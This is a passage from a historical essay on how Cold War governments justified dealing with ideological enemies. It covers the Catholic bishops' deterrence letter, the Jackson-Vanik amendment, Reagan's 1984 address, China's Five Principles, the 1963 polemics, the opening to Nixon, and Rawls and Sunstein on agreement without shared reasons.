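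Two months later Kennedy made a distinction much like the pope's first when he praised the Russian people and condemned their system. The pope's second distinction allowed more, because it permitted Catholics to deal with a communist party or government itself. It also fits the Soviet record fairly well, since Khrushchev had kept Marx's philosophy while changing policy on war to suit new conditions. But a Leninist party claimed that its doctrine guided everything it did, and the pope gave no test for telling when a movement had outgrown its doctrine. Seventeen days after the encyclical appeared, the Italian Communist Party won a quarter of the vote in a general election, and conservative Catholics blamed the pope. They could not show that he had moved any votes, but the Vatican had feared this kind of reaction when it kept Cousins's mission secret.

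Pope John also wrote that in the atomic age "it no longer makes sense to maintain that war is a fit instrument" for correcting an injustice. L'Osservatore Romano's *Peace is more than the absence of war* (2023) interprets this as an end to the idea of a just war. American bishops did not read him that way. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) affirmed every nation's right to defend itself. The bishops adopted it by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*.

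The bishops considered a problem that Kissinger's moral argument does not address. Both superpowers tried to prevent nuclear war by threatening to wage one, but Catholic teaching forbids even intending to kill innocent people. Government officials assured the bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. But the bishops had learned that American war plans listed 60 military targets in Moscow alone, and the officials conceded that a large exchange against military targets would kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities.

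The bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They followed Pope John Paul II, who had said in 1982 that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. Under their conditions, a government could keep nuclear weapons only to stop others from using theirs, so it must not plan to win a nuclear war. It should keep only enough weapons to deter and stop seeking superiority. It also had to consider whether each new weapon would make disarmament more or less likely.

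The National Conference of Catholic Bishops judged the Soviet government harshly but argued for negotiating with it. They wrote that Americans need have no illusions about Soviet repression, and that the two sides might use the same words to mean different things. This was "no reason for not negotiating", though it was a good reason not to negotiate naively. They cited the nuclear agreements already in force as proof that the superpowers shared some interests. They also wrote that Soviet leaders, as well as the Soviet people, were made in God's image.

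The bishops told Catholics that the letter's moral principles were binding but their application to particular policies was not, so a Catholic could reject their advice on a missile in good conscience. One critic, in Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence*, thought their analysis was poor enough to add to the moral confusion. The letter set no date by which deterrence had to lead to disarmament, so no government ever clearly failed the test. The Catholic magazine America concluded on a later anniversary that the nuclear powers had made deterrence permanent.

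### Jackson and the price of trade

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, wanted to use linkage to change how the Soviet government treated its people. In August 1972 the government had begun to charge educated emigrants a heavy tax, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. That October Jackson proposed to refuse normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration, and Representative Charles Vanik took up the idea in the House. Their amendment to a trade bill also denied these countries government credits, but the president could waive it if he received assurances that emigration would become freer.

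Jackson argued that people had a recognised human right to leave their country, and that a government whose people could leave would have to treat them better. The Soviet Union wanted American trade, so he thought the United States should demand freer emigration in return. The Soviet physicist Sakharov supported Jackson's amendment in an open letter to Congress in September 1973, arguing that a heavily armed country that shut its people in was dangerous to its neighbours. If he was right, Kissinger could not separate Soviet conduct abroad from repression at home.

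Kissinger replied that pressure would fail and might do wider damage. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (1974) says he warned senators in March 1974 that trade barriers could bring the collapse of détente and a greater risk of nuclear war. In September, Kissinger said that the tax was no longer in force and that Jewish emigration had grown from a trickle to tens of thousands. He complained that Congress had cast doubt on American reliability by adding its condition after the two governments had made their trade agreement. He also said that Americans could not demand that Moscow suddenly reverse "five decades of Soviet, and centuries of Russian, history". JTA's *Kissinger Says Settlement on Soviet Emigration Issue is Within Sight* quotes Senator Jacob Javits as refusing to signal any change of course on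 the amendment.

On 18 October Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters. JTA's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep J/M-V Legislation Intact* reports the understanding that the Soviet Union would stop hampering emigration and would receive trade benefits and credits in return. Jackson announced at once that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote to Kissinger to deny that Moscow had promised this, and Kissinger did not tell the senators about the letter. Soviet leaders published it in December, two days before Congress passed the trade bill. Congress also capped new credits at a low level. The State Department's history of the affair records that Moscow rejected the terms in January 1975.

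| Year | Jews who left the Soviet Union (rounded) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 35,000 | Moscow stops collecting the tax while Congress debates the amendment |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Kissinger and Jackson negotiate; Congress passes the amendment in December |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow rejects the terms in January |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Moscow wants the Senate to approve a second missile treaty, SALT II |

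Both sides could use these figures. Kissinger's supporters blamed the amendment for the fall in emigration, but most of the fall came in 1974, before Congress passed it. After the Middle East war of October 1973, fewer Soviet Jews may have wanted to move to Israel. Emigration reached its record in 1979, while the amendment was still law, which makes it hard to argue that the law kept people in. In 1984, after détente had ended, fewer than 1,000 Jews left.

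Emigration rose and fell with relations between the two governments, as Kissinger had said it would. But this also suggests that Soviet leaders let people go when they wanted something from Washington, as Jackson assumed. The threat of the amendment probably helped end the tax. Once Congress had passed the amendment, with so little credit available, Soviet leaders had less reason to make a public concession about their own citizens.

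### Solzhenitsyn, Ford and a word

The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn objected to détente on more basic grounds. He had spent eight years in Stalin's camps and prisons, and the Soviet government had expelled him in 1974. In the summer of 1975, two months after communist forces took Saigon, he spoke to American trade unionists in Washington and New York. He told the New York audience there would be no nuclear war, because Soviet leaders were already taking what they wanted from the West piece by piece. In Washington he begged Americans to interfere in Soviet internal affairs as much as they could. He said true détente would require the Soviet government to stop using violence against its own people, submit to checks by a free press and parliament, and give up ideological warfare.

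Solzhenitsyn rejected Kissinger's claim that both sides faced the same danger. He thought only the West felt the fear of nuclear war, and that Moscow exploited it. His experience of the Soviet system, which no American official could match, gave his words great authority. But his prediction that war would not come depended on the West continuing to give way. If Western governments took his advice and resisted everywhere, the risk he dismissed would return. He also set conditions that no Soviet leader of the time could have met, so his policy would have ruled out even a missile treaty that benefited both sides.

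Shortly before the Helsinki conference, President Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, declined to meet Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn for fear of offending Moscow, which infuriated conservatives. Ronald Reagan, a former governor of California, then challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and repeatedly attacked détente in his speeches. Ford beat him in the New Hampshire primary on 24 February 1976 by fewer than 2,000 votes. On the same day, Brezhnev defended détente to his party congress.

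A week later, campaigning in Florida, Ford told a television interviewer that he no longer used the word "détente". He preferred "peace through strength". He continued the missile talks and the grain sales. But Nixon and Kissinger had let the public expect much better Soviet behaviour, and after Angola the word reminded voters that they hadn't got it. The change did not satisfy Ford's critics, and that August the Republican convention adopted a statement praising Solzhenitsyn, which Ford accepted to avoid a fight. Kissinger (1982), in *The Detente Dilemma*, complained that people had urged détente on the administration, hailed it as a turning point, and later blamed it for their troubles.

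In November 1976, days after Ford lost to Jimmy Carter, a group of former officials, scholars and union leaders, including Nitze, launched the Committee on the Present Danger. In their first statement they said the main threat to the United States and to peace was a Soviet drive for dominance, backed by an unparalleled military build-up. A leading member, the historian Richard Pipes, argued in 1977 that Soviet generals believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. He had some evidence, because the Soviet Communist Party had never withdrawn its guarantee that such a war would end capitalism.

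If Pipes was right, Kissinger's case failed, because it depended on both sides fearing war and the Soviet Union did not. But generals in every country plan to win, so their manuals are poor evidence of what political leaders expect. Khrushchev had privately called war unacceptable, and in January 1977 Brezhnev publicly denied that the Soviet Union wanted superiority. The Soviet build-up was real, but the committee probably overstated its pace. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976.

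### Reagan's address of January 1984

Reagan joined the committee in 1979 and won the presidency the next year. At his first press conference, in January 1981, he called détente a one-way street and said that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union "an evil empire" at a meeting of evangelical Christians and warned them against supporting a freeze on nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *President Pledges ‘Rock-Hard’ Realism in Dealing With Soviets* describes him as focusing almost entirely on rebuilding American strength for his first two years. Early on, he made an exception for farmers by lifting the embargo that Carter had placed on grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan.

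On 16 January 1984, the day before a European disarmament conference was due to open in Stockholm, Reagan spoke on television about relations with Moscow (Reagan Library, 1984). He proposed that the two governments work to reduce the use of force in regional conflicts, cut their arsenals and establish a better working relationship. He said that neither country could wish away its differences with the other, but that their first common interest was "to avoid war and reduce the level of arms" (American Rhetoric, 1984). He saw no rational alternative to "credible deterrence and peaceful competition".

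Reagan did not take back what he had said about the Soviet system. A film of the speech in Footage Farm's *President Reagan* (1984) shows him arguing that harsh words did not mean the two sides "can't deal with each other", since Americans did not refuse to talk when the Soviets called them imperialist aggressors. He said he could negotiate now because the United States was in its strongest position in years. At the end he quoted Kennedy's speech at American University, as Kissinger had done in 1974.

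Reagan's case closely resembled Kissinger's, which he had attacked. Both men wanted a strong defence, resistance to Soviet pressure and agreements that did not depend on Soviet good intentions. But Reagan had spent three years building weapons and denouncing communism, so fewer people could suspect him of weakness. He also promised less. Kissinger had presented each agreement as part of a network that would restrain Moscow, so every Soviet intervention abroad counted against his policy. Reagan gave each agreement a simpler purpose and didn't ask Americans to believe that the Soviet Union was becoming more moderate.

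Sceptics noted that Reagan was seeking re-election and that polls showed voters were worried about war. But he had come to a similar view in private. In November 1983, shortly after a NATO exercise that had alarmed some Soviet officials, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States should tell them, without being soft on them, that it had no intention of attacking. If the Soviets were that afraid, their leaders might start a war out of fear, which made it easier to see the danger as one both sides shared.

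Two days later, in Stockholm, Gromyko dismissed the speech and demanded deeds instead of words. A year later, two months before Gorbachev took power, he and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, agreed to open new arms talks. Even Reagan did not persuade everyone on his own side. When he signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the conservative activist Howard Phillips called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

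## China's Five Principles, its attack on Khrushchev and its opening to America

By the 1980s American and Soviet leaders were defending their agreements by arguing that a nuclear war would destroy both countries. Chinese communists also had to explain why they dealt with capitalist governments. Between 1954 and 1971 they gave three different explanations, none of which depended on the fear of nuclear war.

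### Rules that left social systems alone

The Five Principles came out of a negotiation over Tibet. Chinese troops had entered Tibet in 1950, while India had inherited Britain's right to keep military escorts, post offices and trading posts there. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed five rules to an Indian delegation in Beijing at the end of 1953; his *Selected Works* (2020) dates his remarks to 31 December. In April 1954 the two governments put the rules at the head of their agreement on Tibet. They promised to respect each other's territory and sovereignty, not attack each other, stay out of each other's internal affairs, deal as equals for mutual benefit, and coexist peacefully. In June Zhou repeated the rules in joint statements with the prime ministers of India and Burma.

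The principles contain nothing about class, capitalism or which system will win, so a king could accept them as easily as a communist. Within ten years China had signed treaties of friendship with Nepal, Afghanistan and Yemen, all monarchies at the time. A government could sign without giving up any of its beliefs. The principles also rested on the consent of the governments that adopted them, so nobody had to justify them from Lenin's writings. But they named no shared danger, so a government had little reason to keep to them when it badly wanted something they ruled out.

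The Five Principles also required each state to respect its neighbour's territory but did not define the borders. China and India had not agreed on their Himalayan frontier, and in 1962 they fought a war over it. Each accused the other of breaking the Principles.

### Zhou Enlai at Bandung

In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung, Indonesia. Several delegations attacked communism, and some called it a new kind of colonialism. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Zhou decided to hand out his prepared speech in writing and improvise instead.

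In the *Supplementary Speech of Premier Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session* (1955), Zhou said the Chinese had come "to seek unity and not to quarrel". Nearly every country at the conference had suffered under colonialism, he said, and they could seek common ground in that while keeping their differences. He added that he could have asked the conference to discuss Taiwan and China's seat at the United Nations but had chosen not to. This allowed him to state both grievances and still take credit for restraint.

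Zhou then answered the charge of subversion. He said the Chinese had made their own revolution, and since they resented outside interference they would hardly want to interfere in other countries. More than ten million Chinese lived abroad, many with two nationalities, and he offered to settle their status with the governments concerned. He noted that his delegation included an imam, and invited the other delegates to visit China and see for themselves.

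Four days later, in *Zhou Enlai's Speech at the Political Committee of the Afro-Asian Conference* (1955), Zhou offered a motion based on points the other delegates had in common. Some of them disliked the phrase "peaceful coexistence" because communists used it, so he suggested "live together in peace", from the United Nations Charter. A Soviet leader could not have changed the phrase so casually, because his party regarded it as Lenin's, but most of Zhou's audience did not care what Lenin had said.

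Zhou's own phrase became a standard expression in Chinese diplomacy, although translators disagree about it. The 1955 English version used "keeping" differences, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Partners May Have Differences, But They Seek Common Ground* (2022) uses "shelving" them. Keeping a difference, which is mainly what Zhou meant at Bandung, means that each side continues to hold its view, while shelving it suggests that they have agreed not to press it for now.

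He won over many of his listeners, but the common ground he found with them was a grievance against the colonial powers, and in the same speech he accused the United States of creating the tension over Taiwan and openly subverting China. He showed how a communist state could unite with neutral governments, but not how it could cooperate with its main enemy. He did, however, offer during the conference to talk to the Americans about Taiwan. The two governments opened talks between ambassadors that August, and these went on for years with very little result.

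### What China objected to in 1963

The Chinese party at first praised Khrushchev's policy of coexistence. In April 1956 an editorial in its newspaper, People's Daily, commended the Soviet party congress for its "steadfast implementation of Lenin's policy" on coexistence (reprinted in a collection of Communist Party of China documents, 2022). The two parties then fell out. In 1959 Moscow stopped helping China build an atomic bomb and declined to take China's side against India. Khrushchev's withdrawal from Cuba worsened the quarrel, as did the test ban, which Chinese leaders saw as an attempt to keep the bomb from them.

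Peking Review (1963) reported that the Chinese ambassador in Moscow handed the Soviet party a long letter on 15 June 1963, and that the Chinese press published it in full. After the Soviet leaders answered with an open letter, the editors of People's Daily and the party journal Red Flag wrote a series of replies. The 12 December reply, *Peaceful Coexistence — Two Diametrically Opposed Policies* (1963), set out three questions of principle.

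| Question | The editors' answer | Their charge against Khrushchev |
|---|---|---|
| Does coexistence require a struggle against imperialism? | Yes. The nature of imperialism never changes, and imperialists accept coexistence only when conditions force them to | He makes one concession after another and wants to limit the struggle to ideas |
| Can coexistence be the general line of a socialist state's foreign policy? | No. Such a state must also help other socialist states and support oppressed peoples | He treats socialist allies like capitalist countries and deserts the colonies |
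| Can coexistence be the general line of every communist party? | No. Only a party that has won power can coexist with other states. The rest must make revolution | He wants the oppressed to wait until Soviet living standards have overtaken those of the West |

The editors based all three answers on a distinction between states and peoples. They quoted the June letter, in which the Chinese party had said that states practising coexistence may not "touch even a hair of each other's social system". Class struggle and wars of liberation were "quite another thing", because their purpose was to change the social system. A socialist government could therefore exchange ambassadors with a capitalist government while workers in the capitalist country tried to overthrow that government.

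Khrushchev had made nearly the same distinction. He had called the Algerian war sacred and promised to support others like it. The editors themselves quoted a Soviet statement that coexistence did not apply to class struggle inside capitalist countries, but dismissed it as "prevarication". Their better evidence was that Soviet writers had credited coexistence with the revolution in Cuba and the independence of Algeria. If peace between the great powers had won those struggles, a party that cared about revolution would put good relations with Washington first.

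The editors' real objection was that Khrushchev was seeking an understanding with the United States. They called Soviet-American collaboration "the heart and soul" of his policy, and asked whether more than a hundred other countries had no right to decide their own future. They complained that Soviet leaders lost their temper with allies but begged for American friendship, which brought them only humiliation. Some of this was Chinese resentment at being left out, but smaller states also had reason to worry that two powers could settle the world's affairs between them.

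The editors did not object to trade, embassies or treaties with capitalist states, or even to coexistence with imperialist ones. They wrote that socialist states could compel "one imperialist country or another" to coexist, partly by exploiting quarrels among the imperialists. Few readers in 1963 would have read this as referring to the United States, which the editors called the most ferocious imperialist country of all. But the argument proved useful eight years later, during China's opening to the United States.

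The rule about the hair has the same weakness as Khrushchev's rule about territory. A government that arms rebels in another country is helping to change that country's social system, whether or not it calls the rebels "the people". By the editors' reasoning, Chinese support for violent revolution elsewhere did not violate coexistence, but an American hope that communist countries would change peacefully did. They quoted Dulles's statement that renouncing force implied "not the maintenance of the status quo, but peaceful change", and presented it as a plan to restore capitalism. This was a fair reading of Dulles, and Mao Zedong, the party's chairman, had taken such remarks seriously for years. In 1959 he had three of Dulles's speeches translated for his senior colleagues, and the editors quoted from all three.

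A CIA study of Mao's ideology argues that the more extreme version he promoted from the autumn of 1962 was meant mainly to justify his rule against opponents at home. This is plausible because by then his economic campaign, the Great Leap Forward, had ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and some of his colleagues had begun to undo his policies. By attacking Soviet "revisionism", the Marxist term for abandoning the revolution in the name of revising its theory, Mao was also warning them. But he had resented Khrushchev's efforts to improve relations with Washington since at least 1959, so the domestic motive probably intensified the quarrel more than it caused it.

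### Mao and the surviving half of mankind

The December article hardly discusses nuclear weapons. The editors had dealt with war and peace in a separate article on 19 November, which is also in Foreign Languages Press' *Documents of the CPC Great Debate Vol. II* (2022). But Soviet writers kept returning to something Mao had said in Moscow in November 1957.

Mao had told a conference of communist parties that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half. If half died, he said, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and in some years there would be 2.7 billion people again. He said he had once argued the point with the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, asked afterwards what would become of his own country, which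 had only 12 million people.

The Chinese government published its own version of the remarks in September 1963 to show that Moscow had distorted them. In this version Mao also said that China wanted peace because it had not finished building its economy, and would fight only if the imperialists insisted on war. He was saying that socialism would win a nuclear war, not proposing to start one. That had been the official Soviet position when the party condemned Malenkov in 1955.

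Mao also had a practical reason, like Malenkov's critics, to avoid showing any fear of nuclear weapons. China had no atomic bomb until October 1964, and the United States had hinted at using its own against China during the Korean War and the Taiwan crises. But Khrushchev could justify the test ban to his party because he had stopped believing that anyone would be left to enjoy victory in a nuclear war. As long as Mao said the opposite, he could not use the danger of nuclear war as a reason for working with Washington.

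### The marshals and the greater enemy

Mao had more reason to fear Moscow after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Brezhnev declared that a threat to socialism in one country concerned all socialist countries, and he could have applied this to China. According to *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, a collection of translated Chinese documents, Mao wondered whether the invasion was the prelude to a wider war. In January 1969 he ordered the press to print Nixon's inaugural address, though it had never printed an American president's before.

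That March, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in a border river. *Less Revolution, More Realpolitik* (Zhou Yi, 2020) describes the clash as a planned Chinese action meant to teach the Soviet side a lesson. The plan backfired, and after more fighting in August, Soviet diplomats privately asked how the Americans would react to a strike on China's nuclear plants. Many Chinese officials left Beijing, Mao went to Wuhan, and Zhou Enlai moved his office underground.

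Mao had meanwhile asked four marshals to study the international situation. All four had been criticized in the Cultural Revolution, his campaign since 1966 against supposed capitalists in the party, and one of them, Chen Yi, had little power left as foreign minister. They met six times, for 19 hours in all. In July Chen, Ye and colleagues (1969) reported in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the War Situation* that neither superpower was likely to launch a large war against China soon. They thought each superpower saw the other as its real rival and hoped somebody else would do the fighting. But they considered the Soviet Union the more serious threat. They discussed nuclear weapons briefly, concluding that a state that threatened to use them exposed itself to other countries' bombs and that soldiers on the ground would decide the war anyway.

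The marshals gave more practical advice on 17 September, in *Our Views about the Current Situation* (1969), after the Soviet premier, Kosygin, suddenly visited Beijing. They now wrote that the Soviet leaders did intend to attack but could not make up their minds. The decision depended largely on Washington, which would not want a Soviet victory to create an empire larger than its own. Soviet leaders also feared that China might join forces with the Americans, so China would be safer if it was merely seen talking to Washington, even if the talks settled nothing. The marshals recommended resuming the ambassadors' talks when the time was right, and described negotiation as "a means of fighting" both superpowers.

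Chen, who was in political disgrace, went further in a separate note, *Further Thoughts by Marshal Chen Yi on Sino-American Relations* (1969). He proposed talks between ministers or even higher officials, with no preconditions, and called his ideas "wild". He pointed out that China had suggested a meeting of foreign ministers in 1955 and that the Americans had refused. He argued that dropping preconditions would not mean abandoning China's position on Taiwan, because Beijing and Washington could settle that question gradually in higher-level talks.

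### Preparing the party for Nixon

The Politburo, the party's leading committee, discussed the question in late May 1971, after Nixon had offered to come to Beijing and proposed sending Kissinger first. In a report that Mao approved, its members made the withdrawal of American forces from Taiwan their main demand. They also answered comrades who might fear that talks would weaken the American anti-war movement or hurt the Vietnamese, who were still fighting the United States. They replied that any confusion would be temporary, that an American withdrawal from Indochina would help the Vietnamese, and that if the talks failed, Americans would see what Nixon was really like. The leaders also circulated a conversation in which Mao had told the American journalist Edgar Snow that Nixon was welcome as a tourist or as president.

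Kissinger made his secret visit in July. His report to Nixon, *My Talks with Chou En-lai* (1971), lists Marshal Ye Jianying among the officials with Zhou. Ye was one of the four men who had written the 1969 reports. Two days after Kissinger left, Zhou flew to Hanoi to explain the visit to the Vietnamese, who were displeased.

Mao found a precedent in his own negotiations with Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader he had been fighting since 1927. In August 1945 he flew to Chongqing for talks with Chiang, and he told the party afterwards that the right answer to an enemy was tit for tat, which sometimes meant refusing to negotiate and sometimes meant agreeing to. The two parties signed an agreement that October, but the civil war resumed the next year and Mao won it in 1949. Party members could conclude from this that talking to an enemy did not mean giving in to him, though Americans could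 also conclude that Mao negotiated with people he meant to defeat.

Party members also went back to *On Policy*, an essay Mao had written in December 1940, when the communists were allied with Chiang against Japan. The provincial party's writing group in Hubei explained its lessons in Red Flag, and Peking Review (1971), a weekly for foreign readers, printed a shortened translation on 27 August, six weeks after Nixon had announced his trip. The group argued as follows:

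1. The enemy camp is never a single bloc. Its members have conflicting interests, whatever they may wish.
2. The party must therefore work out who is the principal enemy, who is a secondary enemy, and who may serve as a temporary or indirect ally. In 1940 Japan was the principal enemy because it had invaded China. The party opposed all imperialism, but it distinguished Japan from the powers that were not attacking China.
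3. With an ally of this kind the party must combine alliance and struggle. If it only struggles it will isolate itself, and if it only makes alliances it will lose its principles and disintegrate.
4. In this way the party can "crush our enemies one by one".

The writers did not mention Nixon. They told readers that the essay would help them understand the present international situation, listed the United States and the Soviet Union as rivals who also colluded, and left them to decide which was now the principal enemy. In the same issue, Peking Review attacked Nixon for plotting to keep Chiang's government in the United Nations and for fleecing American workers. These attacks gave the leadership some protection against complaints that the party had gone soft.

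The comparison with 1940 was weaker than the writers suggested. Japan had occupied much of eastern China by then, while the Soviet Union had threatened to attack in 1969 but had not done so. The last step, in which China would crush its enemies one by one, was also an odd thing to print in English, because American readers could infer that the United States would be next after the Soviet Union.

Some Chinese teaching material of the early 1970s also justified inviting Nixon and the Japanese prime minister as a way to open the door to revolutionary work among their peoples. This argument kept the old distinction between states and peoples, although Nixon's visit was unlikely to start a revolution in the United States.

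China justified receiving Nixon by pointing to a common enemy. The marshals wrote that both China and the United States regarded the Soviet Union as their enemy, and the writers in Hubei gave a general rule for using one enemy against another. Neither they nor the Politburo argued that the two countries had to cooperate to avoid a war that would destroy them both. An argument based on a common enemy can lead to cooperation very quickly, but it lasts only as long as the enemy does, and it gives neither partner much reason to limit its own weapons.

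It also made China's leaders dislike agreements that Americans and Russians defended as necessary for survival. Zhou Yi finds that the Soviet-American summits after 1972 disappointed Mao because the less the United States feared the Soviet Union, the less it needed China. Yet if nuclear war was a danger to everyone, the summits were good for China as well.

### Albania's protest

The Albanian communists were the best test of whether believers accepted the argument, because their party had strong reasons to accept what Beijing told it. It had sided with China against the Soviet Union since the early 1960s and relied on Chinese aid.

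On 6 August 1971 the Albanian party, led by Enver Hoxha, sent the Chinese leadership a long letter protesting its decision to receive Nixon. Hoxha complained that Beijing had not consulted its ally, called the decision wrong, said his party would not support it, and warned that revolutionaries in other countries would not understand it. His main argument was that communists could not rely on one imperialist power to fight another. He had learned much of this from the Chinese polemics of 1963, in which the Chinese party had asked Khrushchev how he could unite with the main enemy of world peace.

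Hoxha kept the protest private. Two weeks later a Chinese military delegation was in Albania, and Peking Review reported that the Albanian defence minister, Beqir Balluku, had praised China's "correct foreign policy" at a banquet for the delegation. Albania was also leading the campaign at the United Nations to give China's seat to Beijing, which succeeded that October. An outsider judging by public statements would have concluded that Albania had accepted Nixon's planned visit to China.

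The Chinese did not reply to the letter in writing, and in November they declined to send a delegation to the Albanian party congress. In 1977 the Albanian party newspaper attacked Chinese foreign policy openly, and the next year China ended its aid. Hoxha held to his view and lost that aid, so it is hard to dismiss the protest as bargaining for more money.

Hoxha's charge still seems to have bothered Chinese officials in 1975. That March, Geng Biao, who ran the party's relations with foreign communists, gave a talk marked top secret, apparently to tourism officials who would have to answer visitors' questions. Zhou Yi quotes him as saying that China had not received Nixon out of good feeling, that it did not rely on one imperialist country to oppose another, and that "we can use them". Geng was answering Hoxha's objection almost word for word. Zhou Yi notes that Geng also made China sound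 more in control of its relationship with the United States than it was.

Another communist attack came from Wang Ming, a rival whom Mao had defeated decades earlier and who now lived in Moscow. *The "Cultural Revolution" and the Maoist Bid for Cooperation with Imperialism* (1979), which he began in the autumn of 1971, presented the opening as part of Mao's betrayal of the revolution. Wang was not a neutral witness, and his Soviet publishers had their own reasons for printing him. Mao's editors had used much the same language about Khrushchev.

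Nobody inside China could protest as Hoxha did. Mao's designated successor, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country, and Mao later told Nixon that a group opposed to contact with America had fled by air. Historians have found little evidence that Lin fought the policy. Given Mao's authority, the lack of protest is poor evidence of how many party members were convinced.

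### Three Worlds

Mao gave the policy a theoretical basis in February 1974, when he told Kenneth Kaunda, the president of Zambia, that the United States and the Soviet Union made up the First World because they were the richest and had the most atomic bombs. Japan, Europe, Canada and Australia were the Second World. Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia, including China, were the Third World. Deng Xiaoping, then a vice-premier, presented the theory to the United Nations in April and told the delegates that the socialist camp no longer existed.

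Mao had sorted countries by wealth and power instead of by class, so China could work with almost any government that opposed a superpower. The editors' complaint that Khrushchev was dissolving the socialist camp no longer applied. In public, Chinese officials opposed both superpowers but criticised the Soviet Union more harshly. In private, Geng told his audience to concentrate on the Soviet Union. He explained that China counted itself in the Third World because it needed allies, and told them not to give that reason in public.

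This change hurt foreign communists. When General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Chile's socialist president in 1973, China kept its embassy, and Geng argued that if China left, Chiang's government would take its place. In May 1974 the Malaysian prime minister told Mao that he would use soldiers and police to kill the communist rebels in his country. Mao refused to break off relations with the rebels but said that how Malaysia dealt with them was its own policy and China did not intervene. Radio stations in China kept broadcasting for the rebels until 1981, although official Chinese media reported on the rebels less and less.

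In 1963 the Chinese editors accused Khrushchev of sacrificing revolutions to good relations between states. Eleven years later Mao used the principle of non-interference to do something quite similar. He never said he had changed his mind, and he probably thought of it as a matter of priorities, but that distinction would have meant little to Malaysian communists in the jungle.

### Deng and peaceful evolution

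Deng, China's dominant leader by the end of 1978, dropped most of what remained of Mao's view of war. In March 1985 he told Japanese businessmen that peace and development were the two great issues in the world. That June he explained the change to the army's leaders, whom he had to persuade to give up a million soldiers. He said the party had believed that a world war was inevitable and close, but now thought a long peace was possible. He reasoned that only the two superpowers could start a world war, and neither dared to because each could destroy the other.

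This came close to what Khrushchev had told Stassen in 1956. But Deng was speaking as a bystander. He described Washington and Moscow's fear of each other as giving China time to grow rich, not as a danger that China and the United States had to manage together. He also told the army that China had given up Mao's plan to hold back the Soviet Union with a line of countries from Japan through Europe to the United States. With war less likely, China had less need of a principal enemy, and its leaders justified dealing with America mainly by China's need for trade and technology.

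Contact on that scale revived the fear of peaceful evolution that Dulles had raised. In June 1989 Deng sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing, and Western governments imposed sanctions. That November, as communist governments were falling in Eastern Europe, he told Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, that the West was fighting "a third world war without gunsmoke" to turn socialist countries capitalist by peaceful evolution. China still kept its economy open and traded with the countries he accused, while the party tightened its control over politics and teaching.

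Chinese leaders returned to the Five Principles as their main reply to Western criticism. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States had accepted them as a basis for relations in 1972, and Deng had proposed in 1988 that a new international order should rest on them. Zhou had first presented them to reassure neighbours who feared Chinese subversion. After 1989, Chinese leaders used the principle of non-interference chiefly to protect China's own system. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, they could no longer justify working with Washington by pointing to a common enemy.

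## Joint documents that each side read in its own way

Nixon issued a joint document with China in February 1972 and signed another with the Soviet Union in May. A government can justify an agreement to its own believers in their own terms, but believers on both sides read a joint document. So officials needed wording that communists and anti-communists could each defend at home, and they sometimes chose words that the two sides would understand differently.

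### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, asked thinkers in many countries what they understood by human rights. That November the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told a UNESCO conference in Mexico City that people with opposed beliefs could agree on practical rules without agreeing on the reasons for them. His best-known statement of the idea is in his introduction to the survey replies, published in 1949. He wrote that when someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights, they answered, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why".

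The story makes agreement sound easier than it was. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* (Stanford University Press), the anthropologist Mark Goodale recalls finding that the 1949 book was the source of a "stunning claim" about what UNESCO's philosophers had discovered. The historian Samuel Moyn points out in *On the champions of human rights* (Centre for Public Christianity) that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Soviet Union and its allies abstained when the United Nations voted on the Declaration in December 1948, so the main ideological rivals of the time had not agreed on the list.

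The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) what makes such agreements last. He compared a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the terms because breaking them would not benefit it, but would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. In an overlapping consensus, people with different creeds accept the same rules for moral reasons found in their own creeds, so they keep the rules even if they become strong enough to break them. Rawls thought Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had only a modus vivendi, because both believed a ruler should uphold the true religion and either would have stopped tolerating the other once it was dominant.

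In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" to describe how judges with different philosophies can agree on who should win a case, or on a narrow rule, without giving their deeper reasons. He noted that people also do the reverse, agreeing on a broad principle such as free speech while disagreeing about what it requires.

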